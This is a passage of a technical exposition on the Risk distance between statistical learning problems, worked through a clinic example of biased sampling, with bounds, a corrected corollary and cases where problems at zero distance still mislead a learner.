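The first two combinations have 0.22 and 0.08 less probability in the file than in the population. Any coupling must therefore match at least 0.30 of the probability to a different combination, and each of these matches creates a gap for the constant predictors, for predict-x, or for both. The two average gaps add up to at least 0.30, so the larger is at least 0.15. Hence d_R(P, P′) = 0.15.

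Nearly half of the coupling matches older ill patients with records of younger people who are well. Both are typical of their age groups. Predict-x is right about both, always-0 is wrong about the older patients, and always-1 is wrong about the younger people. The file contains mostly people who are well, while the population contains slightly more ill people than well ones, so always-1 performs on the population more like always-0 does on the file than like always-1 does there.

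The diagonal distortion is the smallest distortion possible when every predictor is matched with itself. Here it is 0.21. It cannot be smaller because the risk of always-0 differs by 0.21 between the two laws. The coupling from the Wasserstein example achieves this value, since 21% of its pairs differ in diagnosis and 9% differ in whether predict-x is right. The diagonal distortion is the more relevant of the two numbers for a clinic that trains always-0 on its file and then uses always-0 rather than its partner.

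### Problems at distance zero

Two different problems can be at distance zero, so the Risk distance is a pseudometric. Mémoli and colleagues intend this, because people often write the same task in different ways. Their main example is linear regression. One formulation takes inputs x in n dimensions and fits affine functions a·x + b. Another puts a 1 in front of every input and fits linear functions without an intercept in n + 1 dimensions. The input spaces, the laws and the predictor classes all differ, but every function in one class has a counterpart in the other that makes the same prediction for every case.

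A second example adds a superfluous label. A classifier has to tell a from b, and someone splits b into two labels, b and c, with zero loss for confusing b with c. Any solution to one version gives an equally good solution to the other.

Mémoli and colleagues capture both examples with one definition. A problem P′ simulates P if there is a map f₁ from the inputs of P′ to those of P, and a map f₂ from the responses of P′ to those of P, such that:

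- applying the two maps to a random case of P′ gives a random case of P, with the law η;
- every predictor in either class has a counterpart in the other class with the same loss on corresponding cases, except perhaps on cases of probability zero.

In the regression example, f₁ drops the constant coordinate and f₂ leaves the response unchanged. If the clinic's problem also recorded eye colour but kept the same four predictors, the new problem would simulate the original, because f₁ can drop the eye colour.

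Two problems can be equivalent even if neither simulates the other. For example, one clinic might add eye colour to its records and another might add blood group. A third version of the problem that records both simulates each of them. Problems with a common simulation are weakly isomorphic, and their Risk distance is zero. The converse holds if the losses are continuous almost everywhere and the predictor classes are compact, which roughly means that a finite number of predictors can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy.

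Relabelling is a simulation too. If the clinic reverses both of its codes, so that 0 means older instead of younger and ill instead of well, always-0 becomes always-1, predict-x stays predict-x, and no loss changes. The matching that gave 0.15 is the same as reversing the codes of one problem before comparing it with the other. The Risk distance depends on which losses the predictors incur, regardless of how the answers are named.

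Zero distance is also possible when one class only approximates another. Mémoli and colleagues compare the class of neural networks with a single hidden layer of any width to the class of all continuous functions. The problems with these two classes are at distance zero if the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, the loss is uniformly continuous, and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. The distance is defined as an infimum, so it is enough that the networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like.

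### Two conditions that determine the distance

To justify averaging over cases and taking the worst case over predictors, Mémoli and colleagues start from two conditions that any reasonable distance d between problems might satisfy.

- Condition 1: if P′ simulates P, then d(P, P′) = 0.
- Condition 2: if P and P′ differ only in their losses ℓ and ℓ′, then d(P, P′) is at most the largest value, over h in H, of ∫ |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ′(h(x), y)| dη.

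These two conditions alone do not determine a distance, since a distance that is zero for every pair of problems satisfies both. The Risk distance is the largest pseudometric that satisfies them.

To prove this, let d be any pseudometric that satisfies both conditions, and let γ be a coupling and R a correspondence between P and P′. We build two new problems from these. In both, a case is a pair of cases, one from P and one from P′, drawn from γ, and a predictor is a pair of predictors from R. The first new problem uses the loss of the first member of each pair, and the second uses the loss of the second member. The first simulates P, because ignoring the second member of every pair gives back P, and the second simulates P′ in the same way. By Condition 1 and the triangle inequality, d(P, P′) therefore equals the distance between the two new problems. They differ only in their losses, so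 by Condition 2 this distance is at most the distortion of R and γ. This bound holds for every R and γ, so d is at most d_R.

Anyone who doubts that the Risk distance is right therefore has to reject one of the conditions or the preference for the largest distance. Condition 1 is the one that matters for the clinic. It is convincing for the two forms of regression, where someone who has solved one problem can translate the solution into the other. But a clinic with a biased file does not know that it needs a translation, so it trains on P′ and uses the result on P unchanged.

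Condition 2 allows distances as large as the worst predictor's change in loss, and the Risk distance is also sensitive to bad predictors. Suppose that the response is always 0, the loss is the squared error, and H contains every constant prediction. A second problem is the same except that the response is 0.01 half of the time. The Risk distance between the two problems is infinite, even though they seem close. In the second problem, a prediction of b has a loss of b² on half the cases and (b − 0.01)² on the other half. These losses differ by about 0.02b, whereas any predictor in the first problem has the same loss on all cases. The average gap is therefore at least about 0.01b, which grows without limit as b grows. Mémoli and colleagues offer a variant that takes a weighted average over the predictors instead of the worst case, using probability weights, so absurd predictions can have little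 influence.

### What a small distance guarantees

If h and h′ are matched, their risks differ by at most their average gap in loss, and hence by at most the distortion. So a small Risk distance means that every predictor in either problem has a partner in the other with nearly the same risk. In particular, the lowest risks are close:

|B(P) − B(P′)| ≤ d_R(P, P′).

For losses between 0 and 1, Mémoli and colleagues also show that the constrained Bayes risk B(P) is 1 minus the Risk distance between P and a trivial problem with one possible case, one predictor and a constant loss of 1. Any problem can be matched with this trivial problem in only one way, which makes the distance easy to calculate. It is 0.85 for the clinic's target problem and 0.82 for the training problem, so by the triangle inequality the two problems are at least 0.03 apart. If the trivial problem's constant loss is 0 instead,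 the distance is the risk of the worst predictor in H, which for the clinic is also 0.85.

A stronger result concerns the whole distribution of a predictor's losses, which Mémoli and colleagues call its loss profile. Two predictors can have the same risk but very different profiles. Under squared error, a predictor that is always off by 1 has a risk of 1, and so does one that is off by 10 in 1% of cases and otherwise exact. The Wasserstein distance between their profiles is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98. If each were the only predictor in its problem, the two problems would have the same constrained Bayes risk, but the Risk distance between them would be at least 1.98.

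The distance between two problems can be defined as the Hausdorff distance between the sets of profiles of all their predictors, with the Wasserstein distance measuring the gap between two profiles. It is at least the difference in constrained Bayes risk and at most the Risk distance. Under the 0-1 loss, a profile is just the probability of an error, so the clinic's two sets of profiles are given by the risks {0.55, 0.45, 0.15, 0.85} and {0.34, 0.66, 0.18, 0.82}. The distance between the two problems is 0.11, the largest gap between any of these risks and the nearest risk in the other set.

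When two problems differ only in their probability distributions and the loss is at most 1, each of these quantities is less than or equal to the one below it.

| Quantity | Clinic | How it compares the problems |
|---|---|---|
| difference in constrained Bayes risk | 0.03 | lowest risks only |
| distance between loss profiles | 0.11 | all predictors, with a separate coupling for every pair |
| Risk distance | 0.15 | all predictors, with one coupling for all pairs |
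| diagonal distortion | 0.21 | every predictor with itself, with one coupling |
| total variation | 0.30 | the laws alone, whatever the predictors |

The value rises from 0.11 to 0.15 because all the predictors must share a single coupling. If the coupling could differ between predictors, the gap could be as low as 0.11 for the constant predictors and 0.03 for predict-x, but no coupling achieves both.

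Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random noise, is less stable and can differ greatly between problems that are very close. Mémoli and colleagues take n equally likely inputs whose response is always 0, and let each predictor answer 1 for a single input and 0 for the rest. Every predictor has a risk of 1/n, so the problem is only 1/n away from the trivial problem with a constant loss of 0. Yet its Rademacher complexity for a sample of one case is ½ for every n, while that of the trivial problem is 0. As the sample grows, the difference in complexity between two problems falls to the Risk distance or below, provided that the losses are bounded and the classes are not too rich.

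### Adding up several changes

We can now follow the clinic through several compromises. Suppose that missing an illness really costs 1.2 and a false alarm costs 1.

- The clinic replaces this loss with the 0-1 loss. By Condition 2, this moves the problem by at most 0.2 times the largest probability of missing an illness. Always-0 misses the most, with probability 0.55, so the limit is 0.11.
- It trains on the biased file, which moves the problem by 0.15.
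- It drops predict-the-opposite-of-x from H. Mémoli and colleagues show that a change of class costs at most the Hausdorff distance between the two classes, where the gap between two predictors is the average difference in their losses. The nearest remaining predictor is always-1, which gives a different answer only for older patients, 20% of the file. The limit is 0.20.

Together, the three changes move the problem by at most 0.46, so the constrained Bayes risk changes by at most 0.46. It actually rises from 0.17 to 0.18. The bound is valid but very loose, and its largest term comes from removing a predictor that nobody would choose. The first two terms are also larger than needed to bound the change in the Bayes risk, because the Risk distance accounts for every predictor in the class.

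The method works even when a change affects the response space, where importance weights and total variation do not apply. For example, sorting the responses into bins turns a regression problem into a classification problem. If the original loss is the absolute error and the loss between two bins is the largest loss between any of their members, the distance between the two problems is at most 2 for bins of width 1 and at most 0.2 for bins of width 0.1. Mémoli and colleagues prove more generally that every problem with a compact response space and a continuous loss has classification problems arbitrarily close to it.

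### Shortest paths between problems

If some coupling and correspondence achieve the Risk distance, they give a shortest path, or geodesic, from one problem to the other. Each case on this path is a matched pair of cases, and each predictor is a matched pair of predictors. The loss at a fraction t of the way is (1 − t) times the first problem's loss plus t times the second's. Such a coupling and correspondence exist if both problems have compact predictor classes and losses that are continuous almost everywhere, as finite problems do. In the clinic example, the midpoint is 0.075 from both the target and the training problem, and its lowest risk is 0.165, halfway between 0.15 and 0.18.

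Pooling equal numbers of fair and biased records gives a law in which 65% of the patients are younger. The pooled problem is 0.075 from the target problem and 0.105 from the training problem. These distances add up to 0.18, more than the direct distance of 0.15, so the pooled problem is not on a shortest path between the two. The best matching between the pooled and target problems swaps the two constant predictors, while the best matching between the pooled and training problems matches each with itself.

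### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

For a finite problem and a fixed correspondence, finding the best coupling is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The obstacle is the number of correspondences, which is 41,503 between two classes of four predictors and almost 25 million between two classes of five. The clinic's risks ruled out every correspondence except one, but in larger problems many predictors may have similar risks.

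Mémoli and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the distance between two finite problems is zero is at least as hard as the graph isomorphism problem. A graph is a set of vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their vertices. The proof turns a connected graph into a learning problem. Each case is a vertex drawn uniformly at random, and the response is the same vertex. The loss is the number of edges on the shortest path from the predicted vertex to the true one. The class H consists of one constant predictor for each vertex. If two such problems are at distance zero, their predictors must match in a way that preserves every shortest-path length, so the graphs are isomorphic. Any fast test for zero distance would therefore also be a fast test for graph isomorphism.

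No known algorithm solves every case of graph isomorphism in time polynomial in the number of vertices n. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, proved the best worst-case bound so far, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of n. For 1,000 vertices, that is about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, whereas an n³ algorithm would need a billion. But graph isomorphism is probably easier than the hardest problems in NP, since nobody has shown it to be NP-complete, and many practical instances are easy. The theorem is therefore a fairly weak obstacle. Mémoli and colleagues expect computing the exact distance to be NP-hard, as it is for the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, but they do not prove it. They regard the Risk distance as a tool for proving guarantees, for which upper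 and lower bounds are enough.

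## How far does biased sampling move a learning problem?

The clinic's age-based recording moves its problem by a Risk distance of 0.15. To calculate this, we had to know both distributions in full and search over the ways of matching predictors. Mémoli and colleagues prove upper bounds on this distance that require much less information, mainly how uneven the sampling is.

### Changing only the law

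Take two problems P and P′ that differ only in their laws, η and η′. For any two cases z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′), let c be the largest difference in loss that any predictor has between them:

c(z, z′) = sup |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(h(x′), y′)| over h in H.

Two cases are close under the distance c if every predictor does about equally well on both. Proposition 44 of the paper bounds the Risk distance d_R(P, P′) by the Wasserstein distance between η and η′ computed with c. It also bounds that Wasserstein distance by ℓ_max × TV(η, η′) if the loss never exceeds ℓ_max.

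1. Match every predictor with itself. This is one of the permitted correspondences, so d_R is at most the diagonal distortion, which is the smallest value over all couplings γ of sup ∫ |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(h(x′), y′)| dγ over h in H.
2. Take the supremum inside the integral. No predictor's gap on a pair of cases exceeds c(z, z′), so the diagonal distortion is at most the smallest value of ∫ c dγ, which is the Wasserstein distance.
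3. Replace c by its largest possible value. Since c is 0 for identical cases and at most ℓ_max otherwise, its average is at most ℓ_max times the probability that γ matches two different cases. The smallest such probability is the total variation distance.

For the clinic, the first step raises the value from 0.15 to 0.21 and the second raises it to 0.30. The third leaves it at 0.30, because for any two different kinds of patient at least one of the four predictors is right about one and wrong about the other. If H contained only the two constant predictors, c would be 0 for any two patients with the same diagnosis. The Wasserstein distance would then be 0.21, total variation would still be 0.30, and the true Risk distance would be 0.11.

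The second step can lose far more than it does here. One example is the thermometer that always reads 0.05 degrees too high, so that no new reading equals an old one. Suppose H contains every rule that predicts illness above some threshold, with the 0-1 loss. Some threshold lies between any two different readings, so c is 1 for every pair with the same diagnosis, and the Wasserstein distance is 1. But if we match each patient with the same patient measured by the new thermometer, each rule changes its answer only for patients at a single reading. If no reading accounts for more than 5% of patients, the Risk distance is at most 0.05.

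The proof matches each predictor with itself, so the bounds also hold for the Connected Risk distance, a stricter version that permits only correspondences under which any connected set of predictors has a connected set of partners. This version therefore reflects the shape of the risk as a function of the predictor, which matters for learners that move downhill in small steps and can get stuck in a local minimum. Mémoli and colleagues show that if two problems are at Connected Risk distance δ, every valley in the risk deeper than 2δ has a counterpart in the other problem whose lowest point differs in risk by at most δ. Under the 0-1 loss, a bias that shifts the distribution by 0.02 in total variation can therefore create new valleys at most 0.04 deep.

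### Uneven sampling and missing groups

Corollary 45 applies the proposition to biased samples. The total variation distance is the difference η′(B) − η(B) for the event B that contains exactly the over-represented cases, those with sampling density g above 1. This difference is the integral of g − 1 over B. Both laws have total probability 1, so the probability that over-represented cases gain equals the probability that the others lose, and each is half of ∫ |1 − g| dη. For a loss between 0 and 1 this gives

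d_R(P, P′) ≤ ½ ∫ |1 − g| dη.

In the clinic, g is 1.6 for younger patients and 0.4 for older ones, so |1 − g| is 0.6 for everyone and the bound is 0.30. The bound also equals the average of |s − E[s]| divided by 2E[s], where s is the selection probability. Here that is 0.3/(2 × 0.5) = 0.30.

The second part of the corollary concerns a sample that covers only a region A of the possible cases and represents that region fairly. Then g is 1/η(A) inside A and 0 outside, and the bound becomes

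d_R(P, P′) ≤ 1 − η(A).

If the clinic's file contained no older patients, the bound would be 0.50, but the exact distance would be 0.25. Every predictor would have a risk of 0.2 or 0.8 on that file. Always-0 has a risk of 0.55 in the population, so its risk would differ by at least 0.25 from that of any predictor we match it with. The distance would also be at most 0.25, because if we match each constant predictor with the other and the remaining two with themselves, one coupling gives a gap of 0.25 for all four pairs.

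The bounds are twice the true distance in both examples, but no better bound is possible from g alone. Suppose that every patient were ill and H contained only predict-x, which is then wrong about all younger patients and right about all older ones. With a single predictor there is only one correspondence, so the Risk distance is at least the change in that predictor's risk. The risk is 0.50 in the population, 0.80 on the clinic's file and 1 on a file of younger patients only. The distances from the population are therefore at least 0.30 and 0.50, and since these values equal the bounds, they are exact. A class with one predictor attains the bound if the predictor has the maximum loss on every over-represented case and no loss on the rest.

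### The missing factor

The paper states the corollary for any problem, but the proof works out the total variation distance and then relies on the proposition, which multiplies it by ℓ_max. The printed inequalities therefore hold only for losses of at most 1. Suppose that the clinic expresses the cost of a mistake in money and puts it at 100 instead of 1. Every gap in loss grows a hundredfold, so the Risk distance rises from 0.15 to 15, while the printed bound stays at 0.30. The correct bounds are

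ℓ_max × ½ ∫ |1 − g| dη and ℓ_max × (1 − η(A)),

which give 30 and 50 for the two files. The slip has no consequences for the paper's other results, since its proof about finite samples uses the proposition with the factor in place. It does matter to anyone who takes the corollary by itself and applies it to a cost in money or to squared errors.

Step 3 only uses a limit on the difference between two losses, so the factor can be the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is sometimes smaller than ℓ_max. For example, if the clinic's loss were 1 for a correct prediction and 2 for a mistake, ℓ_max would be 2, but the bound would still be 0.30.

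### When the loss has no upper limit

Under squared error, a small change in the responses was enough to make the distance between two problems infinite, and biased sampling can do the same. Suppose there is only one possible input, the response is 0 or 1, the loss is squared error, and H contains every real constant. Half the responses are 0 in the target, but 90% are 0 in the sample.

Any coupling must match at least 40% of the probability so that both responses are 0, because 50% of target cases and 90% of sampled cases have the response 0. For the same reason, it must match at least 40% so that the target response is 1 and the sampled response is 0. Let b be a constant in the target problem and a its partner in the sampled one. The partner's loss is a² in both groups of pairs, so the average gap is at least

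0.4 |b² − a²| + 0.4 |(b − 1)² − a²| ≥ 0.4 |b² − (b − 1)²| = 0.4 |2b − 1|.

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so choosing a different partner cannot reduce it, and it grows without limit as b grows. The Risk distance is therefore infinite, whereas the printed corollary gives 0.40.

The bias does much less harm than the infinite distance suggests. Least squares on the sample would choose 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises the expected squared error in the target from 0.25 to 0.41. As in the earlier example, the infinite distance comes entirely from absurd predictions. If H contained only constants between 0 and 1, the distance would be exactly 0.40, because the lower limit above and the proposition would both give that value. With constants between −10 and 11, it would be 8.4. The Risk distance for squared loss therefore depends heavily on how the analyst bounds the class.

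### Weighting the predictors

Instead of cutting off the class, the analyst can use the weighted variant of the distance, with a probability distribution λ on H. The analyst might base the weights on prior beliefs about which predictors are likely to do well, or give less weight to complicated ones. In the resulting Lp-Risk distance, a coupling ρ of the two sets of weights replaces the correspondence, and an average replaces the supremum:

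d_R,p = inf over γ and ρ of ( ∫ ( ∫ |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ′(h′(x′), y′)| dγ )^p dρ(h, h′) )^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is a plain average over predictors, and larger values of p give more influence to those with large gaps.

Proposition 89 is the counterpart of the earlier bound, for two problems with the same weights. It replaces c(z, z′) by

( ∫ |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(h(x′), y′)|^p dλ(h) )^(1/p),

the p-average of the difference in loss between the two cases. The proof again matches each predictor with itself, and Minkowski's inequality, the triangle inequality for such averages, justifies exchanging the order of integration.

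In the example with real constants, suppose that λ is a normal distribution with mean ½ and standard deviation 1. The average of |2b − 1| is then 1.60, so the distance for p = 1 is 0.4 × 1.60 = 0.64. For p = 2 it is 0.80. Both values are exact because the lower limit of 0.4 |2b − 1| still holds for each b. In the clinic example, equal weights on the four predictors halve the bound for p = 1. The biased file moves probability only between age groups, and patients of different ages differ in the losses of exactly two of the four predictors, so the bound is ½ × 0.30 = 0.15.

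The weights have to fall off quickly enough to keep the distance finite. If λ were a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the distance between the two problems with real constants would be infinite again. For linear regression, Mémoli and colleagues require the data to have finite second moments and the coefficients to have finite moments of order 2p, so that the p-average of the risks is finite.

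A small weighted distance also does not ensure that the constrained Bayes risks are close, as a small Risk distance does. Suppose that predict-x has a weight of 0.01 and the clinic removes it from H and gives its weight to always-1. The two predictors differ only on younger patients, who are half the population, so for p = 1 the problem moves by at most 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Yet the constrained Bayes risk rises from 0.15 to 0.45. Mémoli and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which concerns the loss profile of a predictor drawn at random according to λ. The weighted distance is therefore informative about the best predictor only if the analyst already gave substantial weight to predictors like it.

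### Several defects in a row

Real files usually have more than one defect. Suppose that, besides the age bias, the clinic's records system replaces the diagnosis in a random 10% of records with the result of a coin toss. Half of these replacements are right, so 5% of all records end up with the wrong diagnosis. If we match each record with its altered version, any predictor's loss differs on 5% of them, so this step moves the problem by at most 0.05. By the triangle inequality, the two defects together move it by at most 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

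Mémoli and colleagues prove a more general form of the relabelling bound. If the loss changes by at most C for each unit of distance between two responses, then noise that moves the responses by δ on average moves the problem by at most Cδ. If the chance of relabelling depends on the input, the bound is half the average chance. The average is taken over the distribution of the problem to which the noise is applied, so the bound depends on whether relabelling happens before or after the biased sampling. For example, relabelling 20% of older patients and no younger ones moves the problem by at most 0.05 in the population, where half the patients are older, but by at most 0.02 in the biased sample, where a fifth are.

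The sum can overstate the combined effect. The final distribution of the clinic's relabelled file gives probability 0.616 to younger patients recorded as healthy, 0.184 to younger patients recorded as ill, 0.028 to older patients recorded as healthy and 0.172 to older patients recorded as ill. Its total variation distance from the target is still 0.30, because relabelling moves probability only within an age group, and the file still has too much of both kinds of younger patient and too little of both kinds of older patient. The exact Risk distance is also still 0.15. The noise therefore makes the records worse without moving the problem further from the target in either distance.

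### More records of the same kind

By Theorem 69, a file's empirical problem P′ₙ converges to the problem its cases come from, which for a biased file is the training problem P′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the target P to P′ₙ differs from d_R(P, P′) by at most d_R(P′, P′ₙ), which goes to 0 with probability 1 as the file grows. For the clinic, the distance from P to P′ₙ therefore converges to 0.15.

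The proof reduces everything to a finite table in three steps, and applies the same steps to the true problem and the empirical one:

- Replace H by a finite set of predictors such that every member of H is within a small ε of one of them.
- Sort the responses into finitely many bins, which moves the problem by at most ε.
- Merge all inputs that the remaining predictors treat alike, which does not move it at all.

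Only finitely many kinds of case remain, so by the law of large numbers the total variation distance between the observed and true shares goes to 0. Proposition 44 turns this into a bound on the Risk distance. Adding up the distances along the chain gives a total of at most 6ε for a large enough file, and ε can be as small as we like.

This argument gives no general rate of convergence, since the table may need many more cells as ε shrinks. Mémoli and colleagues expect the rate to depend on how close the problem is to simpler ones. The clinic's problem is already a finite table, so its rate is easy to find. The average total variation distance between a file of n cases and the law they come from is at most half the sum of √(q(1 − q)/n) over the four kinds of patient, where q is the probability of each kind. This bound is about 0.69/√n for the biased file, or less than 0.007 with 10,000 records,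 and about 0.75/√n for a fair file. A hundred patients drawn fairly from the population therefore form an empirical problem within 0.075 of the target on average, while a million biased records stay close to 0.15 away, which is a version of the big-data paradox for whole learning problems.

The theorem also requires a compact predictor class, and the example with real constants shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose we sample without bias from the target, where half the responses are 0, and a share q of the sampled responses is 0. By the argument above, the average gap is at least |q − ½| × |2b − 1|, which is again unbounded unless q is exactly ½. An unbiased sample of 1,000 responses is exactly balanced only about one time in 40, and otherwise its distance from the target is infinite. The weighted distance does converge. For p = 1 and the normal weights used above, it is 1.60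 × |q − ½|, typically about 0.02 for 1,000 responses.

### Different kinds of selection, similar bounds

When selection depends only on the input, as under covariate shift, the bound for a loss of at most 1 reduces to the total variation distance between the two input distributions. The clinic could compute its 0.30 from the ages on file and the patient list, without any diagnoses. When selection depends only on the response, the bound is the total variation distance between the two response distributions. If the clinic kept the records of every ill patient and a quarter of the well ones, 83% of the people on file would be ill instead of 55%, and the bound would be 0.28.

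When selection depends on both the input and the label, computing the bound requires their full joint distribution. Suppose the clinic records every older patient who is well, one in 21 of the older patients who are ill, and one in seven of the younger patients. The file then has the right mix of ages, but only 30% of its older patients are ill instead of 90%. The bound is 0.30, as for the original file.

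| How records enter the file | Bound from g | Diagonal distortion | Risk distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| by age, 80% younger | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| younger patients only | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| all ill patients, a quarter of the well | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| by age and diagnosis, ages as in the population | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The first and last rows have the same bound but need different remedies. Weighting by age corrects the first file completely but leaves the last one unchanged, because its ages already match. The exact Risk distance is no better as a guide, since it is smallest for the last file. It is smallest there because it pairs always-0 in the population with predict-the-opposite-of-x on file, which also has a risk of 0.55, and predict-x in the population with always-0 on file.

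All three numbers in the third row are equal. Always-0 is wrong about exactly the patients the file over-represents, so its risk rises from 0.55 to 0.83. No predictor has a risk on the file closer to 0.55 than that, so no other matching gives a smaller distance.

The bound also stays the same if the sample and target distributions are swapped, because total variation distance is symmetric. The distance is 0.50 if the file lacks the older half of the clinic's patients, which reweighting cannot repair. It is also 0.50 if half the file consists of older people whom the clinic never treats, which is harmless.

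Separating the two components of a shift requires a different measurement. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) first couples the inputs of the two samples by optimal transport, with an added penalty that keeps the coupling stable when the samples change a little. It then estimates how far the responses differ between matched inputs. This gives one number for the change in inputs and another for the change in the response given the input. When the response is partly random, the second number is biased, and the paper bounds this bias by the irreducible error. In the clinic's problem, where even the best rule errs on 15% of patients, that bound may be large compared with the shift itself. The method also needs responses from both distributions, and the clinic has no diagnoses for its unrecorded patients.

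*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers both selection and covariate shift when some cases have no recorded outcome. It assumes that selection depends only on observed variables, so the unlabelled cases still give information about the inputs and the selection process. That assumption fits the clinic's age-based recording but not the file in the last row of the table, where selection depends on the diagnosis.

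### Models of bias that nobody has yet studied this way

Mémoli and colleagues treat a biased sample as any probability distribution with a density relative to the target, however the bias arose. In their closing discussion, they suggest future work on concrete models of sampling bias and name two, distribution shift (as in the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues) and selection bias (in Meng's sense). As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have done this.

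Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that bounds based on the discrepancy between source and target distributions rarely guarantee high accuracy on the target. They instead assume that some unknown projection of the features unifies the two distributions. Under that assumption, a learner needs far fewer target samples to reach high accuracy, and they derive bounds for linear maps and neural networks.

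A first step towards Meng's model is to treat the population as a finite list of people and add each person's number on the list to the input, without changing the predictors. This does not move the problem, because the new version simulates the old one. The file is now the population restricted to the people on record, so the second part of Corollary 45 bounds the Risk distance by 1 − f, where f is the recorded fraction. For the clinic this bound is 0.50, which is worse than 0.30 because it also counts the chance differences between patients of the same age. For a poll that reaches 1% of voters the bound is 0.99, whereas Meng's identity put the error of such a poll at about 2.5 points, because the identity includes the correlation between being on file and the quantity of interest. A useful bound on the Risk distance would need a similar limit on the correlation between being on file and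 the loss, for every predictor in H at once.

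## Can two problems be close while the trained predictor fails?

Two problems can even be at Risk distance zero while the trained predictor fails. Suppose that 75% of a clinic's patients carry a common virus, and that the clinic needs a single policy for everyone. H then contains only always-0, which treats nobody as a carrier, and always-1, which treats everybody as one. The clinic records carriers with probability 0.1 and other patients with probability 0.9. Of every 1,000 patients, it records on average 75 of the 750 carriers and 225 of the 250 others, so carriers make up 25% of the records.

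| Predictor | Target risk | Training risk |
|---|---|---|
| always-0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| always-1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The learner picks always-0, which is wrong for a quarter of the file and three quarters of the actual patients. Always-1 would have been wrong for only a quarter of the actual patients.

### Why the distance is zero

To calculate the Risk distance, we match always-0 in the population with always-1 on file, and always-1 in the population with always-0 on file. We also match carriers in the population with records of non-carriers, and non-carriers with records of carriers. This is possible because carriers are 75% of the population and non-carriers are 75% of the file. Always-0 is wrong about exactly the carriers, and always-1 is wrong about exactly the non-carriers, so their losses agree on every matched person and record. The same holds for the other pair of predictors, so the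 average gap in loss is always zero, and the Risk distance is zero.

Mémoli and colleagues call two problems strongly isomorphic if there are one-to-one maps between their inputs, their responses and their predictors that turn one law into the other and leave every loss unchanged. The two virus problems are strongly isomorphic, which is the strictest of the paper's notions of equivalence. Strongly isomorphic problems simulate each other, so the distance between them is zero under every pseudometric that satisfies Condition 1. Replacing the Risk distance with another such pseudometric would therefore not help.

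The failure can be arbitrarily bad. If a share q of the patients are carriers, and the clinic records them at ((1 − q)/q)² times the rate of other patients, carriers make up 1 − q of the file. With q = 0.99, the trained predictor is wrong for 1% of the records in the file and 99% of all patients, yet the Risk distance is still zero.

This can also happen under covariate shift. Suppose the input x is the result of a perfect test for the virus, so y always equals x, and recording depends only on x. The distribution of y given x is then the same on file as in the population. H still contains only the two constants, so all the risks are as before, and the Risk distance is again zero because we can exchange the two inputs along with the two responses. Now add to H the predictor that outputs x and the one that outputs its opposite. The distance remains zero, since we can match each of these with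 itself, but the learner now picks the predictor that outputs x, which is never wrong. The trained predictor can therefore succeed completely or fail badly when the distance is zero.

The two virus problems are equally difficult. The lowest risk in both is 0.25, and a learner who sees eleven cases drawn at random from either problem picks that problem's worse constant predictor about 3% of the time. The trouble comes from training on one problem and using the predictor on the other. A small Risk distance guarantees that some predictor has a risk in the population similar to the risk of always-0 on file, but here that predictor is always-1.

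### Following one predictor

The diagonal distortion D rules out this exchange because it matches every predictor with itself. In the virus example, D is 0.5. It cannot be smaller, because the risk of always-0 differs by 0.5 between the two laws. The matching that reaches this value pairs 25% of the probability as carriers with carriers, 25% as non-carriers with non-carriers, and the remaining 50% as carriers in the population with non-carriers on file. Each constant predictor has different losses only on the pairs in that last group.

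The risks of matched predictors differ by at most the distortion, so |R_η(h) − R_η′(h)| is at most D for every h in H. The learned predictor's target risk is therefore at most its training risk plus D. For always-0, this bound is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which equals its actual target risk.

The paper's results on sampling bias are stated only for the Risk distance, but they also bound D because their proofs match each predictor with itself. For losses of at most 1, Corollary 45 therefore bounds D by ½ ∫ |1 − g| dη. Here g is 1/3 for carriers and 3 for the others, so the bound is 0.5.

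Since D is at least as large as Δ, the largest risk gap, the excess-risk inequality gives

R_η(ĥ) − B(P) ≤ 2D.

In the virus example, the right-hand side is 1, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. The actual excess is 0.5. The learner can do better by using the training risks: if ĥ has a lower training risk than every other candidate predictor by more than 2D, it is also the best on the target. Suppose the clinic records carriers at r times the rate of other patients. Always-1 then has the lower training risk whenever r is above 1/3, but the learner can use this test to confirm that it is the right choice only when r is above 5/9.

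D also satisfies the triangle inequality among problems that share a predictor class, because we can join a coupling of the first and second laws to a coupling of the second and third. In the original clinic, age-based recording gives a D of 0.21, and replacing a random 10% of diagnoses with coin tosses adds at most 0.05. No predictor's risk can therefore change by more than 0.26, and the largest actual change is 0.19. If the clinic uses age-based recording and also drops predictors from H, the bound on excess risk grows by the resulting rise in the lowest target risk. Keeping only the two constant predictors raises the lowest target risk by 0.30, so the trained predictor's excess risk over the best of all four predictors is at most 2 × 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.72, and the actual excess is 0.40.

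One reason to use D rather than Δ, which is smaller, is that D gives more information about how losses occur together. Suppose the four kinds of patient are equally common in the population, and the file contains only younger patients, half of them ill. Each of the four predictors has a risk of 0.5 under both laws, so Δ is 0. But always-0 and predict-x are wrong together on 25% of the population and 50% of the file, so the file would mislead a clinic that wanted to use one predictor to check the other. D is 0.25 here, and the chance that two given predictors are both wrong can change by at most 2D.

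### The Connected Risk distance

Mémoli and colleagues designed the Connected Risk distance for learners that can get stuck in a local minimum. The ordinary Risk distance is of little use for predicting when this will happen.

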